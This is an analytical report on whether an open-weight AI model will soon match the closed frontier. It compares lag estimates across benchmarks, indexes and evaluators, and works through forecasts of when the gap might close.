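# Will a leading AI model soon be released with open weights? Developers' commitments and the evidence

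## What counts as an open-weight model matching the frontier

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest AI models as of December 2026, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Open-weight models are a few months behind, and most of the good ones are Chinese. Whether one will soon catch up depends partly on what counts as catching up, and on which of developers' many statements about openness are promises.

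### Weights, and what publishing them does

To run a language model, a program turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights in an order set by the model's design. The result is a probability for each possible next piece of text. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, says a model has three parts: the design or "architecture", the weights and other parameters, and the code that runs it. The weights are by far the largest part. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the current flagship model of Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, as "3T-class", which means it has roughly three trillion parameters.

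A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner, while the weights stay on the company's computers. The developer can filter what goes in and out of the model, refuse customers, fix faults quickly or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends that control. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that users can often remove the guardrails meant to stop it from helping with hacking or bioweapons. A developer can delete its own copy from Hugging Face, a site where many open-weight models are published, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

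Meta published a model named Muse Spark Open in October 2026 with extra safety training meant to make it harder to misuse without filters around it, according to the model card quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). In the card, Meta also advises users to add their own guardrails, but they can choose not to.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the hardware they need. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of a broad index, and the best one for a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below. Most people would therefore probably use a frontier open-weight model through a cheap online service run by a company other than its developer. Unlike a closed model, it could also be run by any firm, government or criminal group with enough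 hardware, without the developer's permission.

### Open weights and open source

News reports and developers often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's definition of that term requires much more than released weights. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot share, provided it describes where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, describes the definition slightly more strictly, as including the training data itself.

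Hardly any developer near the frontier publishes the data recipe for its models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included it. A permissive licence does not make up for this omission. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's figures carry a licence the Initiative has approved, but that this alone does not satisfy its definition of open-source AI. Some less capable models are more open. The European Open Source AI Index finds OLMo, from the research lab AllenAI, much more open than Meta's Llama models, in which little except the weights is open. A Swiss public consortium has also released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

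This report counts a model as open-weight if its weights are released, whatever its licence allows, because anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it for their own purposes and remove its safeguards. Without the training recipe, they cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it, which matters to researchers and auditors but does little to hinder misuse. Muse Spark Open therefore counts as open-weight, although its licence restricts some commercial uses.

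### The public frontier and the internal frontier

The public frontier is the best score that any model available to outsiders has reached by a given date. The internal frontier also counts models that developers have built but not released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) drew this distinction when OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 while holding back, for months, another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition.

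Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a safety assessment from August, has a section on how it covers unreleased models. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company disclosed two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. Its researchers were already relying heavily on the stronger one, "Model 2", to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement, though a smaller leap than an earlier model had been. Anthropic has released newer Claude models since, so the disclosure only shows the gap between its internal and public models at that time.

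For the more recent *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. These accounts are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But some of the unreleased models' abilities have been shown publicly. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

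Outsiders cannot score a model they cannot use, so any practical test has to compare open-weight models with the public frontier. An open-weight model could therefore match the frontier because closed developers had stopped releasing better models. On December 3, 2026, the best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare models over time. Mills's sources describe a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did that, 368 would remain the score to reach, and an open-weight developer that kept improving would reach it. For everyone who has to buy or download their AI, the open-weight model would then be as good as the best closed one, though the strongest internal models might be a generation ahead. Raschka cautions that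 labs may have reached today's scores earlier with private models, so lags counted from public releases can understate the distance to the internal frontier.

### Two routes

An open-weight model could reach the public frontier in two ways. In the first, "leader opens", a developer already at the frontier publishes the weights of its best model. This takes a decision but no new research, so it could happen in a day and could not be predicted from benchmark trends. In the second, "opener leads", a developer that already publishes weights catches up with the best closed model. Progress toward this would show in benchmark trends, but we cannot predict from them whether the developer will still want to publish once its model is good enough to sell at a frontier price. A leak or theft does not count as either route, because it would not be evidence of what developers choose to publish.

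Meta's October releases show why the definition of "leader opens" has to include "best model". A few days before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta unveiled a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Lambert judged Muse Wonder to be behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He placed Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models released in the summer. So a company close to the public frontier did publish weights that week, but not those of its best model. If it had published Muse Wonder's weights instead, the release would have nearly met the definition.

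### Three tests of a match

In the loosest sense, an open-weight model matches the frontier if it scores at least as high as the best publicly available closed model on one benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. A stricter definition requires this on a broad index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, on the day the weights become public. The strictest definition also requires equal performance in real work.

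Open-weight models have already matched the frontier on a single benchmark. According to Mozilla, Moonshot's Kimi K3 went straight to first place on LMArena's Frontend Code Arena, where developers vote blind on website code, when it came out in the summer of 2026. But there are many benchmarks, and a developer can choose which results to advertise and which rival to compare its model with. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro, the open-weight successor to K3, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. That is well above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% but slightly below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

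Benchmarks can also mislead because they tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark is a product of its era, so no single set can rank models across several years. It says that no one used DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but the paper fairly contrasts R1 with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

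A broad index is harder to game, and two are in wide use. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models are about four months behind on average in 2026. The other is the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which one open-weight model has come close to matching the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on October 23 that the model had scored 55 points, two more than GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

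This test uses the date a model's weights are released, because a model that matches the frontier when it is announced can fall behind before anyone can download it. K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own service on October 23, but its weights weren't released until November 4, so it was in effect a closed model for twelve days.

Index scores can also mislead, since an average can hide a weakness in one area. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index (166 to 164) but lower on the software-engineering part (164 to 167). The scores also don't always compare the same kind of system. Mozilla notes that the scores for two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, describe deployed systems with fallbacks, while an open-weight entry is usually the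 bare model.

An open-weight model should be judged against the frontier on real work. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and research planning, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met that standard, including the top two on Epoch's index. To match the frontier, an open-weight model would only have to come as close to that standard as the best closed model does. An index score is a poor guide to whether it does. In September, Mozilla put the best open model only three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index. But on GDPval-AA v2, in which experts grade professional work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula (1/(1 + 10^(−92/400))), Fable 5's work should win about 63% of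 side-by-side comparisons.

Tests of real work are expensive, few and new. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) needed 14 specialist partners to assemble the 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which cover fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering, so whether an open-weight model equals the frontier in real work will always depend on whose work is tested.

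A hypothetical release shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose a developer opens its online service for a model named Heron on March 1, 2027 and publishes the weights on March 20. At launch, Heron tops a mathematics benchmark and ties with the best closed model on a broad index at 64 points. On March 12, a rival launches a closed model that scores 67 on the index. When Heron's weights come out, it still matches the best closed models on the mathematics benchmark but no longer does on the index. It would have matched them on both if the weights had come out at launch. Even then, it could still have failed a test of real work if experts who compared finished contracts and software preferred the closed model's version in 60 cases out of 100.

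### "Imminent", and four kinds of statement

A release is imminent if it will come within about six months, which from early December 2026 means by early June 2027. This cutoff is a convention. It is long enough for a developer to finish and publish a model it is already training, and short enough that current scores and promises are still informative. Someone drafting a law would reasonably want a longer period.

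A promise to release weights is most useful as evidence when it names a model and a date, because anyone can then check whether it was kept. Moonshot AI announced on October 23 that the full weights of K3.1 Pro "will be released by Nov 4". The weights were on Hugging Face by November 5, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms.

A company's general promise to keep publishing the weights of future models has no deadline, so no one can point to a date when the company broke it. The company can also technically keep the promise by publishing a weaker model while its best one stays closed. A conditional intention, such as to publish if safety tests go well or if the business case holds, commits the developer to even less. If the developer alone judges whether the condition is met, outsiders can't tell an unmet condition from a change of mind.

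Praise for openness is not a commitment to release weights. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs calls for the United States to develop more open models, but it does not commit any developer to publishing weights. Praise from a chief executive is not a commitment either, although headlines tend to treat it as a plan. Dated and general promises are commitments, while a conditional intention commits a developer only if the condition is met.

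As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the public frontier, all with closed models. Moonshot leads the open-weight developers. In Raschka's December 3 comparison, its Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

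## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and eight months behind the best public closed ones. Most are based on how old a closed model is by the time an open-weight one equals it. The estimates differ because they use different tests and different rules for what counts as equal, and because some describe a single day while others average over months.

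### Measuring a lag

An open-weight model's lag at release is the time between the day its weights became public and the day outsiders could first use a closed model that scored at least as high on a given index.

Raschka did this with the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October to track models on one continuous scale. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index is useful for comparing new models, but its tests change between versions, so a score of 55 on one version can't be compared with a 55 on the next.

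Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index. The first public closed model at that level was Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. If Moonshot had published them on October 23, when it opened the model to users of its own service, the lag would have been 52 days.

By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. A closed model first reached 337 on September 1, and that date is fixed, so the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes weights that score higher. Then it drops and starts growing again. If a new open-weight leader came out every three months, each two months behind at release, the lag would range from two to five months and average three and a half. The average lag is therefore longer than the lag at release for the same models.

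Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was much further behind. It scored 323 when its weights came out on December 1, and Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days earlier.

A lag doesn't depend on how good the best closed model is today. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on December 3, but K3.1 Pro's lag would still have been 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 400. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the same method to the Intelligence Index. In its example from June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which put it 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, even though Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

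This also means that an open-weight model can match the frontier and still have a lag. If no closed developer had released anything better than Fable 5.1 after September 1, K3.1 Pro would have equalled the best public model in November, with a lag of 64 days.

The measured gap can also depend on how the comparison is made, because the closed frontier rises in steps and an open-weight model usually scores between two of them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) distinguishes three methods: count from the next closed model above, count from the next one below, or fit lines through the scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which falls between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). K2.6 was five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than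 eight counting from GPT-5. A straight line between the two closed models passes 151.6 in late September, which gives a gap of just under seven months.

Raschka counts from the closed model that scores above the open-weight one, which gives the shortest lag of the three. This is sensible because only a model with at least the same score has demonstrably reached that level first. But it slightly understates the lag, because that closed model is usually somewhat better than the open-weight one.

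### Near misses from 2024 to 2026

Open-weight models have seemed to catch up with closed ones before. When Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024, it presented the model as the first open one at the frontier. Raschka puts its lag at 71 days, which matches the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13. By this measure, Meta had equalled a ten-week-old model, a shorter lag than that of most later open-weight flagships.

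DeepSeek-R1 caused more excitement in January 2025 and was further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a newsletter from that month which said R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, which is the time between OpenAI's release of o1-preview and o1-mini, the first o1 models, on September 12, 2024, and R1's release on January 20. If R1 had scored as high as the full o1, which Epoch AI dates to December 17, its lag would have been 34 days. On this index, R1 therefore probably rivalled the early version of o1 rather than the full one.

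Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding and finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text answers. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

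Moonshot's own results were more mixed than the headline. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third overall and found it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Raschka's figure of 95 days for K3 fits that judgement, because GPT-5.5 came out 95 days before the date Moonshot set for releasing the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was more sceptical. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), he put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

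The shortest lag Raschka gives is 64 days, for K3.1 Pro. Llama 3.1's lag, more than two years earlier, was only a week longer.

### Other yardsticks

Epoch AI's latest general estimate, dated May 29, 2026, is that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and counted back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. In October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

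"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Each score on the index is uncertain because it is estimated from whichever benchmarks the model has been tested on. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6, for example, has an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. To allow for this, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the older closed model in at least 5% of these reruns, even if it scored lower in all the others. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

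Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, an independent evaluator, and found that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. A model's "50% horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When a closed model reaches twelve hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the best open-weight model should be at around seven. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and individual models may be well above or below the fitted trend.

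The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked only at hacking in its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. It also tested whether they could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

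On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it, so AISI put the lag at four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or can't carry out a long plan.

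In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similarly at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They compare models only on the benchmarks that mattered in each period, rather than on a single index. For the first period, they compare Meta's Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests that include school mathematics problems and short programming exercises, which are now useless for telling good models apart.

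They argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and catch up. In the current period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They find that the time needed to catch up has halved with each period.

Comparing models by period avoids scoring current models on outdated tests, but the authors choose the periods, the benchmarks and the models that mark the start of each period. The method also measures how long open models take to catch up with a closed model that has since been replaced. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the current period. At that rate, they would have released about three more by the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5.

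GLM-5.2 went through so many of these tests that it shows how much the answer depends on the yardstick.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
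| Benchmarks for agents, Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April, differ by a similar amount. AISI found it five months behind on the short hacking tasks, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind overall. So when two published estimates come from different tests, a difference of two or three months between them is weak evidence that the gap has changed.

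### Why points and months disagree

Mozilla quotes Epoch's average gap as 8 points, or about four months. But the frontier on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take nearly seven months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's lenient rule. Under the strict rule the lag is six months, which leaves only about one month to explain. Much of that month probably arises because the frontier advances in steps. The look-back method dates the lag from the first closed model above the open-weight one, while the division method assumes steady progress. For Kimi K2.6, looking back gave five months and division gave just under seven.

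The two calculations also respond differently to new releases. Suppose open-weight models are 8 points behind and Anthropic releases a model that is 8 points better than any earlier model. The gap doubles to 16 points, which converts to almost fourteen months by division. The lag found by looking back doesn't change, because the open-weight model still matches the same older closed model. If closed developers then release nothing for three months, the gap in points stays the same while the lag grows by three months.

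The lag matters more than the gap in points to anyone preparing for the misuse of open-weight models. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. The gap in points is the better measure of whether an open-weight model matches the frontier, since a match means the gap is zero on the day the weights come out.

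The gap in points has fluctuated, however. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put it at 6 points in April, and Mozilla put it at 3 in early September. By late October, a series of American releases had widened it to 12, and Artificial Analysis said K3.1 Pro would cut it to 3 once the weights were released, according to a Chinese commentary by She Zongming, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). A few days later it was 12 again, this time because the index had changed.

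### Do benchmarks flatter open-weight models?

That change is the best available evidence that they do. On October 27, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index, so 60% of the index now uses questions or answers that developers can't see. K3.1 Pro led GPT-6 Astra by two points on the old version but trailed it 46 to 57 on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both.

Cloutier and colleagues say developers can easily raise a model's score on a public test by training it on many very similar tasks. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models plausibly do more of this, which would explain why their models tend to do worse on private tests. Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

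The new index doesn't isolate the effect of keeping tests secret, though, because Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects. It added tests of scientific research and of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's code, and K3.1 Pro may simply be worse at these. Public scores also aren't always inflated. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis measured 67.2% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly above Moonshot's own figure. That benchmark stayed in the new index, so the wider gap must come from the others.

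Another worry is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model might do well on the kinds of task its developer collected outputs for and worse on everything else. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for K3's uneven results, and Mowshowitz also thinks K3 is partly distilled. Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own changes to the model's design. She points out that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though American companies had tightened their defences against distillation in the meantime.

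This argument shows that Moonshot can make progress without easy access to its rivals' outputs, but not how much faster it would have progressed with that access. Distillation would also build in some lag, however good a developer's engineers were, because a developer that depends on a closed model's outputs has to wait for that model to exist. It could get very close to the frontier this way, but it would need something else to get past it.

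The scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were obtained with fallbacks, meaning that a request goes to another model when the first one doesn't answer it. This could raise or lower the scores. A fallback adds points on questions that the main model would have left blank, but if the fallback model is weaker, the score understates what the main model could do without restrictions. The product's score is the right one for a customer choosing between services, but it is less useful for judging which developer has trained the better model.

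Mowshowitz notes that all of K3's benchmark results used its maximum effort setting, at which it typically generated far more text than Fable 5 or Sol did on similar tests.

Lags counted from public releases also leave out the time developers hold finished models before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that, if Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Amazon must also have spent time testing Ergo before publishing it, so counting from the end of training would make Ergo's lag 289 days (175 plus 114) minus that testing time. The correction therefore depends on the difference between the two companies' delays, which nobody outside them knows.

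### Where the gap is wider or narrower

Kimi K3 did far worse at hacking than its general scores suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Closed models had suddenly improved at hacking in the spring, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its earlier results couldn't show whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

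In a test published on December 8, AISI found K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held since July, so the hacking ability of open-weight models has risen about as fast as that of the leading closed ones. Epoch's index of hacking ability showed a slightly longer lag in October, with GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

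Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to have trained for. The best score on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag can mean a much lower score. The gap is also wide for very long documents. According to Mozilla, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41% at finding several facts scattered through about a million tokens (pieces of text).

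Open-weight models nearly match closed ones in some kinds of coding. K3 scored 88.3 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol, and beat closed rivals on tests of spreadsheet work and web research. It trailed by more on FrontierSWE, which uses real software-engineering tickets, scoring 81.2 to Fable 5's 86.6. The models' developers ran most of these tests themselves.

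Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though K3 scores higher on their own benchmarks. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. This is one firm's informal preference, but it is consistent with the private tests and the expert-graded work on which Fable 5 beat K3. In real work, open-weight models are probably further behind than the 64 days that separated K3.1 Pro from Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index.

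## Forecasts of when the gap closes

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, wrote the forecast *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) on June 22. He plotted how many months the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on the Intelligence Index and found that the lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on December 3.

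On December 3, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, so the line was wrong by about three months. Raschka used the Progress Index, and Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in the Intelligence Index since June, so his figure doesn't strictly continue Dborin's series. But no open-weight model had caught up on either index.

Dborin had doubts about the line and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes. The average lag on these was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. That figure was also too high for December, but by less than two months.

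He attributes the difference to coding. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, the lag of open-weight models had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately. In an average of 18 lags, a rise of less than a month in each of the other 17 cancels out that fall.

The headline index combines scores rather than lags, so subjects in which scores rise quickly have more influence on it. For example, an index might be half coding and half science, with closed models gaining four points a month in coding and one in science. An open-weight model that is one month behind in coding and seven months behind in science has an average lag of four months. On the index, it is 5.5 points behind and closed models gain 2.5 points a month, so its lag is only 2.2 months.

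The 18 benchmarks are also a skewed sample. They include the headline index itself, three narrower indexes and two versions of the same mathematics competition, so some skills count several times.

Dborin's line also required open-weight models to speed up sharply. They lagged by about 3.4 months in June, so to close the gap 5.4 months later they would have had to cover 8.8 months of closed developers' progress, advancing 1.6 times as fast as closed developers had been. If the two indexes are roughly comparable, open-weight models went from matching the closed frontier of early March to matching that of September 1. That is a little under six months of progress, enough to keep up with closed models but gain very little on them.

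### When two trends meet

A better forecast would compare how fast each side is improving. Suppose the length of task that open-weight models can do doubles every *a* months, and the length that closed models can do doubles every *b* months. Each month, open-weight models gain 1/*a* doublings and closed models gain 1/*b*. If open-weight models start *g* doublings behind, they catch up after

*g* / (1/*a* − 1/*b*) months,

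provided *a* is smaller than *b*. If the two are equal, the gap stays at *g* doublings forever, and if *a* is larger, it grows.

In its September report, Mozilla fits trends to METR's data and estimates that the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of 0.8 doublings (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Open-weight models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 doublings a month, so at these rates they would catch up in 0.8/0.075, or about 11 months. Counting from the start of September 2026, that is late July 2027, slightly too late to count as imminent. If closed models started at 12 hours and open-weight ones at seven, both would then be able to do tasks that take a person about 46 hours.

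Mozilla doesn't make this forecast. It says that the gap "resets every release cycle", which suggests that the gap won't close permanently. The forecast is also very sensitive to small errors, because the formula divides by the difference between two similar numbers. If open-weight models doubled every 4.5 months instead of 3.9, they would need 20 months to catch up.

We can check the two doubling times by projecting them backwards. They imply that a year earlier, in September 2025, open-weight models were 1.7 doublings behind, a lag of more than nine months. This fits AISI's internal tests of hacking, which found a lag of six to ten months for much of that year. But Epoch AI's general index gave an average lag of only three months for the period up to October 2025. If Epoch was right, the gap hasn't been closing nearly as fast as Mozilla's figures imply.

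### If closed developers speed up

The 11-month figure also depends on closed developers keeping to their old pace, and Anthropic has apparently sped up. METR examined Anthropic's pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

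METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

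If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, *b* would fall from 5.5 months to 2.75. Closed models would then improve faster than open-weight ones, and the crossing would disappear. Any speed-up of more than 1.41 times (5.5/3.9) is enough to remove the crossing. The table changes only *b* and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Doubling time for closed models | Basis | Time until open-weight models catch up |
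|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend | 7 months |
| 5.5 months | Mozilla's fit | 11 months |
| 4.2 months | Mozilla's fit, sped up 1.3 times | 40 months |
| 3.9 months | Same as open-weight models | Never |
| 2.75 months | Mozilla's fit, sped up twice | Never |

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier update to METR's data, gives another reason to doubt the 5.5-month figure. It reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, half the original seven, which would also rule out a crossing. The post warns that METR's tasks are all coding tasks, which AI companies work on disproportionately, so the trend could be an artefact of what METR measures.

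Simply halving *b* has two problems, however. METR measured the speed-up on an index of benchmark scores, and nobody has shown that a point on that index always corresponds to the same increase in task length. Mozilla's figure of 5.5 months already includes some models from after October 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.6, so halving it counts part of the acceleration twice.

METR's estimate for Anthropic may not apply to closed developers in general, either. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4 times, almost exactly the threshold at which the crossing disappears. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even the estimate for Anthropic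 alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

More data might not settle the matter soon. METR warns in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that this progress is also becoming harder to track. The faster *b* changes, the more a forecaster needs good recent measurements of it.

The biggest uncertainty is how *a* will change. If open-weight developers also doubled their speed, their models would catch up in about five months rather than 11, because both sides would be progressing twice as fast. METR's finding could therefore mean that open-weight models never catch up or that they catch up sooner, depending on whether their developers get the same speedup.

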